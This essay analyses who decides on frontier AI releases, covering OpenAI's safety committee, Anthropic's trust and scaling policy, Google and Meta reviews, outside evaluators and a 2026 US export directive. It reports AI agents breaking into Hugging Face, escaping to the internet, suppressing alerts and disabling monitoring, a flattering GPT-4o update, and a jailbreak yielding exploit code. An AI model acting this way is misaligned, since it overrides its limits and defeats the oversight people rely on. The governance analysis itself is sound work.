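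OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Earlier that month, Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team they led, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Altman, the chief executive whose launches the new committee would discuss, sat on it with three other directors and several senior employees. According to Carrier Management (2024), the committee's task was to make recommendations to the board, so its role was advisory.

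After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance of safety, and the board agreed. In September 2024, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder reported that the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI also disclosed that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and test results for its o1 model. The company released a preview of o1 four days before announcing the changes, so Altman was probably still a member during that review.

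Management kept the first decision on releases. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees these decisions. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" threshold, and must also have them during development if the capabilities reach "Critical". On this description, a launch that management approved would go ahead unless the SSC intervened, so the committee had a veto.

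### What California negotiated

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that can pursue profit alongside a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit, could have challenged the plan. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records. Paragraphs 8 to 14 contain most of the terms relevant to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

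These concessions let the nonprofit keep part of its earlier power. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign Not For Private Gain, explains that the nonprofit had previously controlled the whole commercial business, while OpenAI's first restructuring proposal would have left it with no say over safety. The nonprofit ended up with control over safety and security decisions and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Not For Private Gain is critical of the restructuring but considered this outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

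On safety and security, paragraph 8 requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors therefore can't argue that a delay would cost too much, but they can still argue that it would let a less careful competitor get ahead. A director could make that argument sincerely or use it to disguise a concern about revenue.

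Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and refers to powers that the nonprofit's board gave it in September 2024. It also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. This could mean that the company needs the committee's agreement before it acts, or that the committee has approval only in effect, because it can veto a launch. OpenAI (2025) had earlier described the existing practice as oversight of major releases with authority to delay them, which fits the second reading better.

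The contract presumably specifies what happens if the committee can't reach a decision before a launch date, but neither OpenAI nor the attorney general has published it. The scope of the committee's authority is also unclear. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. Signing that contract was arguably a safety decision, even though it didn't involve releasing a new model.

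Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives any safety information the board receives. This prevents the company from briefing its directors on safety without also informing the chair. It doesn't help if managers tell neither the board nor the chair, as happened with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

The SSC's strongest power is in paragraph 11, which lets it require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the risk thresholds would allow the release. Suppose a model scores just below "High" on every test but often deceives the people testing it. Paragraph 11 would let the committee refuse the release on its own judgement, even if management objected that the model had passed. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's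 authority.

Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others. Paragraph 13 lets the nonprofit ask the company for staff, models and research at no charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, at least one director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Altman cannot revoke these rights alone, so they are more than the kind of promise Baker and colleagues describe. Ending the memorandum requires both sides' written consent, and the attorney general can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. Enforcing the contract between the nonprofit and the company would be more awkward. If the company released a model against the SSC's wishes, the nonprofit could sue it or replace its directors, but most of the people deciding this would also be directors of the company.

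A year later, OpenAI described the process in looser terms, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group "and overseen by" the SSC. This wording does not require every release that raises a safety question to wait for the committee. However, a web page can't amend a contract, and "may" could just allow for minor decisions that need no review.

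### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He testified that the company had not pushed back.

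The delays caused by the committee's questions may be better evidence of its control than its formal requests. Kolter described launches that waited for a final review while employees gathered more data, as they would if the committee had to approve releases. But managers may have chosen to wait because the delays were short, or because a dispute with the committee would have been embarrassing.

The two formal requests are harder to judge because Kolter's quoted testimony does not identify the models, the length of the delays or what management wanted. If the engineers were already worried, the committee may have changed little. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Suppose a committee that makes difficult demands would meet no resistance 80% of the time, while one that asks only for what management will accept would never meet any. The chance of two requests without pushback would be 64%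 for the first committee and 100% for the second, so the record would be slight evidence that OpenAI's committee is the second kind.

Some delays have come from outside the SSC. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) links a two-week gated rollout of GPT-5.6 to informal pressure from the US government.

Kolter testified under oath, and nothing in the public record contradicts him, so there is good reason to believe that the SSC can delay some releases. But OpenAI's willingness to accept those delays is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the committee tried to halt a flagship model for six months while competitors were about to release their own.

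### Who works for the committee

The SSC consists of part-time board members. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the trial that the nonprofit had no staff for safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by September Not For Private Gain had found no sign that any of the nonprofit's staff worked on overseeing the company. Unless OpenAI has assigned people to the SSC without announcing it, the committee depends on tests and summaries from employees of the company it supervises, whose managers also decide how to organise the safety teams.

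Paragraph 13 already gives the nonprofit's board a remedy. The board could ask for ten researchers and full access to a model before launch, and the board's own view of what it needs would prevail. If the committee has no staff, this is probably because the board has not insisted on any.

Nine of the nonprofit board's ten members also serve on the company's board. Kolter is the only exception, so every other member of the SSC is a director of the company whose releases the committee may halt. Six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. D'Angelo's company Quora, for example, is a major customer. Eight of the ten, including Kolter, joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, which makes 80% of the board co-opted by the measure Coles and colleagues used. However, Kolter's two requests suggest that a director who joined after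 Altman took over can still object.

The company's shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if votes follow shares, removing a director without its support would take about 90% of the remaining votes. Shareholders cannot remove members of the nonprofit's board, so they cannot take away a seat on the safety committee. A committee member who also wants to keep a seat on the company's board may still care what investors think.

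Not For Private Gain also raises concerns about a warrant that gives the nonprofit extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This requires average growth of about 17% a year, so the nonprofit benefits if OpenAI grows quickly. The warrant probably creates only a weak incentive to approve any particular model, because a one-month delay would take up less than 1% of the 15 years. It would create a stronger incentive to avoid a long halt to all new releases.

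By September 2026, OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director that paragraph 14 requires. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The company also had not published its first annual report on progress towards its mission. Both obligations fell due around late October, so Not For Private Gain's September review was too early to show whether OpenAI met them. OpenAI could meet the director requirement if just one director resigned from the company's board, and eight of the ten directors would then still serve on both.

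An outside auditor could give the SSC information that does not come from management. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies that calls for such auditors and an independent board committee to evaluate their reports. But the companies choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

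### Decisions outside the release review

A committee that reviews major releases can miss a harmful update to an existing model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses. Some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the launch, and later said it had weighed the testers' impressions against the other results and made the wrong decision.

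The testers had an advisory role, and OpenAI responded by giving their concerns more weight. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the measurements looked good. This changed what the people running the launch had to consider, but they were still company staff. In its explanation, OpenAI did not say that the SSC had any part in the original decision. The Preparedness Framework may not have helped the committee much here, since its thresholds concern severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not flattery.

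In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on unreleased models, so the SSC had no launch to stop. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's reports and press coverage, employees had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What employees knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
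| May | Agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages | Did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from the evaluation | Advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired the server, which also erased the agents' message board |
| 7 July | The server was working again | Resumed the cyber evaluations |
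| Mid-July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Traced the attack to OpenAI's agents |

People decided to continue the evaluation in June and to resume testing in July, though OpenAI has called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that monitors designed to read the models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

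If the committee did not know, its chair's right to receive everything the company's board receives was too narrow, because engineers and incident responders had the important information. If it did know, it may have had the authority to act, since paragraph 9 covers model development as well as deployment. But paragraph 11, which grants the explicit power to halt, covers only releases. A committee member who wanted to stop a test in June would have had to argue that "mitigation measures" include stopping research.

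OpenAI's legally enforceable policy has a similar gap. In May 2026, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework mostly covers models OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the older Preparedness Framework also covers internal use.

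California's attorney general sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and the company in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the court could decide it without ruling on whether the SSC did its job. The suit could still take some decisions away from OpenAI, because the attorney general wants a judge to order changes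 in how the company operates.

### Who stopped the work in 2026?

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times after the attack. In August, it paused some training and testing of a new model, Astra, because the model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to reach the threshold.

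The Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at that level, although OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. The company therefore had to decide what was safe enough while it prepared to release Astra. Whoever writes the standard in that situation has much of the control, because later reviewers of the launch will judge the model against it. The SSC could demand more under paragraph 11, but Not For Private Gain still had little information in September about how the committee had used its powers.

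Later that month, a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These pauses must have been expensive, so somebody at OpenAI was able to stop important work. But if the chief executive ordered them, they are not evidence that the safety committee could have forced him to.

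It is also unclear who held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, but did not say who made the decision. Management may have decided on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, or the SSC may have ordered a halt. Management may also have dropped the launch because it expected the SSC to refuse, in which case the committee influenced the decision without voting.

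Management is the most likely decision-maker, because the framework lets it decide first and it had strong reasons of its own to be cautious after the summer's incidents. But this is an inference from the rules and circumstances. A dated record showing that managers still wanted to launch when the SSC objected would be much better evidence of the committee's control than anything Kolter described.

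OpenAI has since built a stronger way to stop research. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about the risks. In November, the company announced Control Room, a system that ties this requirement to the software that runs its models.

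*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room works. Each research job gets an identification number, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A job that uses agents must have an approved safety case. If a monitor detects a problem, it can signal Control Room to end the job, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job can run.

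Control Room resembles the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because work stops without authorisation even if the people doing it want to continue. It also blocks everything if it breaks down. Unlike a simple lock, however, it relies on a monitor to detect problems, and a job would continue if the monitor missed an escape. According to the attorney general's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

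Control also depends on who approves the safety cases, just as control of the nuclear locks depends on who holds the code, but Raj's account does not identify the approver. If the SSC approves them, or can withdraw approval, it has a power over testing that it did not visibly use before the Hugging Face attack. If managers approve them, Control Room gives managers more control over researchers without giving the committee any control over managers. The system also covers research, while OpenAI uses separate tools to withdraw models customers already use.

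## Who decides on releases at Anthropic, Google and Meta?

Anthropic, Google and Meta have not published any rule like the one that lets OpenAI's SSC halt a release. Managers at all three decide whether to launch a model. Other people can choose directors, review the evidence or give advice, and a few public episodes give some idea of their influence.

### Anthropic's trust can replace directors

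Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove some of the company's directors but doesn't share in its profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They hold this power through a special class of stock, Class T. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors they can elect rises gradually. By October 2026, when Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board.

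This right does not cover releases. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to order the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to cancel it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again, but they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The threat of replacing directors might influence the company over several months, but it would be of little use against an imminent launch. The Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, according to Anthropic, but they don't have to follow its advice.

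Stockholders may be able to override the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, raises the concern that a large enough supermajority could rewrite the Trust's rules. It quotes a press report that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, owned no voting shares and so would not count towards that supermajority. Their exclusion protected the Trust from those two companies, but also meant that fewer stockholders had to agree to change it.

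The share offering gives Anthropic's seven co-founders much more say in such decisions. A new company, Founder LLC, will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can decide the outcome of most shareholder votes.

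If that share also counts in a vote to change the Trust, nobody could change it without the founders. If a change needed 85% of all votes, for example, the other shareholders could not reach that threshold alone, while the founders would need about 70% of the other votes. The Trust would then be well protected against investors, but less well against the managers it is supposed to supervise.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports from the filing that stock exchange rules let Anthropic do without a fully independent nominating committee because the Trust controls most board seats. The filing also shows that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Guo and Masulis found that boards became more willing to dismiss failing chief executives when nominating committees had to be independent, so the exemption could matter, though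 less for the seats that the Trust fills.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but its directors can. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a proposed $3 million share purchase involving Liddell. A fund set up by another director, Reed Hastings, has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Directors could still vote for a delay after these purchases, but each purchase would weaken the separation from shareholders that the Trust was designed to provide.

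No dispute between the trustees and Anthropic's managers appears to have become public, so it is hard to know whether the trustees would use their power to replace directors.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's main rule about releases is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous the model is. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and then informed the board and the Trust. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, was appointed as the officer. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Trust, so the trustees could only advise on changes to it.

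In May 2025, Anthropic changed its safety policy eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of protections. The new version no longer required security against theft of the model's weights by many employees who already had access to the systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, criticised the change at the time. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but Anthropic relaxed a standard that it had to meet itself.

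A much larger revision took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

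Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Kaplan told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. The company added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

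These are serious reasons, but they applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Competition was always going to be the main reason to break it. If a company can drop a commitment to pause once the disadvantages of pausing look too great, that commitment is the kind of promise Baker and colleagues describe. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

The policy still had some force before the revision, because Anthropic had to change it in public, explain why, and accept the damage to its reputation. A company with no policy would not have had to do this. California's law on advanced AI makes such changes a little harder. It requires large developers to follow their published safety policies, but lets them change a policy if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid a penalty under this law by rewriting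 a rule before acting against it.

Anthropic has also held back a model when its policy did not require it to. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. According to the document published with the model, this decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Management was able to keep a valuable product off the market, and did so two months after dropping the pledge. As with OpenAI's pauses, this doesn't show whether anyone else could have forced management to act.

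Outsiders can review and criticise the new risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed a section of the February 2026 report about the danger of models automating AI research. The section covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

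METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed, so the criticism seems to have changed the company's written argument. But METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, which was too late to affect the release.

### Google's reviewers and the word "experiment"

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Google was planning a faster way to approve AI products. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) described an internal presentation that proposed a "green lane" to shorten reviews of possible harms.

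Google reviewed its chatbot, Bard, that March. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) reported that two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their manager, Jen Gennai, reportedly edited their assessment to remove their recommendation against the launch and play down the risks. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) also reported that she had overruled the recommendation.

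Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document, added further risks, and then sent it to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings to users. She said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment and not a full product.

Even if Gennai's account is entirely right, the reviewers could only advise on Bard's launch, not stop it. Once managers called the launch an experiment, the reviewers could not even advise against it. The managers acted much like the hypothetical head of product who labels a risky model a minor update. The objections may still have affected how Google launched Bard. The company attributed the limited release, which had a waiting list for people in the United States and Britain, partly to these debates.

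Google used the same label in March 2025, when it let the public try Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. It told TechCrunch that it had not published a report because the release was experimental. These are only two cases, but in both, the people who wanted to launch also chose the category that determined which checks applied.

The leaders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought stronger protection than internal review. They spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Olson (2021) reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

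DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Google owned and funded the laboratory, so it didn't need to give up control, and the founders could only threaten to leave. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of both. The promotion probably gave him more influence over Google's products than DeepMind's independence would have, but Google can remove him from the job.

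Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework now requires staff to write a safety case if a model reaches a level at which it could cause severe harm. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Google's reviewing bodies have included a Responsibility and Safety Council, an AGI Safety Council for the most extreme risks, and a company-wide council for trust and compliance. On paper, the framework gives reviewers a right of approval, which is stronger than what the Bard reviewers had. But those reviewers are Google's own executives and employees, and no public dispute has shown what happens when a council and a product team disagree.

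### Meta moves reviews to software and product teams

Meta openly transferred an approval right in the other direction. For years, human reviewers had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached users. Allyn and Bond (2025), in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, described internal documents outlining a plan for software to handle up to 90% of these reviews, including those covering AI safety and risks to young people.

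Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet. The team itself checks that it has met them. It can ask for a human review, but no longer needs one by default. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those, and that people would still handle new and complicated issues.

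That defence depends on how well the questionnaire sorts the projects. Suppose five projects are dangerous, and the teams describe two of them in a way that makes them look routine. The human reviewers will never see those two, however carefully they examine the other three. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that product teams are not experts in privacy and that Meta judges them largely on how quickly they launch. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the person who writes the proposal now also decides how much the principal learns about it.

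The old human reviews were not always strict either. In August 2025, Reuters revealed Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and removed them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), which covers the company's most capable models, requires Meta to withhold a model that significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe until it has reduced that risk. Senior managers make the decision, and they answer to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. He controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so neither investors nor directors can remove him against his will.

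In September 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies can restrain themselves. Reviewers may have persuaded a reluctant Zuckerberg, or he may have agreed with them from the start.

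### Staff who must raise problems but can't settle them

Many people in the industry describe being in the same position as the reviewers at Google. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They found a disconnect between the companies' published principles, what staff did each day, and what ended up in the products.

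Product launches were the first obstacle, because an ethics worker who raised a problem late was asking colleagues to miss a deadline. The second was that managers rewarded teams for meeting numerical targets, and ethical harm was hard to quantify. The third was frequent reorganisation. An ethics worker might spend six months winning a product manager's trust, then have to start again when the company moved that manager to another team. Staff without authority depended on such relationships and took a personal risk whenever they pressed an objection. The risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

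In *It's about power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers rather than ethics staff. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, on five continents and in many kinds of organisation. The engineers easily identified ethical problems, from ordinary bugs to military uses of their work, but even relatively powerful engineers often could not get them resolved. Some feared losing their jobs or visas, and others found that their employers had no incentive to listen.

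Both studies rely on volunteers, who may have agreed to talk because they were frustrated, so we can't use the studies to estimate how often such staff fail. They are better evidence of why such staff fail. The findings suggest that training engineers to notice more problems would do little unless somebody also has the time and authority to act on them.

### Are the promised outside evaluators in place?

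In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, with "employee-like access". By late November, Anthropic's first evaluators were at work, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements, at least one of which had not yet begun.

Anthropic has given six METR employees laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological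 risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in more detail.

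| Evaluator | Developer | Status in late November 2026 | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people in place | Its own findings, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four-month pilot for six people, no start date announced | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six-week pilot from early December | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |

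OpenAI has kept considerable control over what its assessors see. It selects the employees Apollo's team may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work.

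*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

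The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people.

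The terms that the companies and evaluators have announced don't let any evaluator stop a release. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But a bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish a report, and any pressure on the company would have to come from directors, customers or a government. The companies also choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors.

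The evaluators also have a limited set of questions. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore rate a deception test excellent without learning whether managers launched a model that had failed it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment for early 2027 that would come closer to this question by covering how test results inform release decisions.

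Reports from outsiders can still change a decision if they reach someone with the power to make it. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's SSC and can take complaints about access directly to the committee. These findings can include results on unreleased models that Transluce may not publish. The SSC would then have evidence about a model from people who do not work for OpenAI's managers, and could use it to demand a delay if it arrived before the launch.

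## Can a government take over the decision to release a model?

Unlike a board committee or an outside evaluator, a government can punish a company that disobeys. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Both companies had wanted to sell these new models widely, and both complained in public. They complied anyway, although no federal law required developers to get approval before a release.

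### An order that took a model offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive. Export controls limit which foreigners may receive sensitive goods or technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this one covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

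The directive did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A company that already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The order's practical reach therefore depended partly on how Anthropic's customers had signed up. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

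The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The vulnerabilities were minor, and less capable models could find them too. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. It also complained that the government had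 given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process.

Most of the public information about this technical dispute comes from Anthropic, which had strong reasons to play down the danger. The government may have had concerns that it did not share.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations.

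In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes those requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

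The company also committed to giving government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working on a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Anthropic does not describe these commitments as conditions for lifting the controls, and some continue work that began before June. But it announced them on the day the controls ended, which suggests that they helped settle the dispute.

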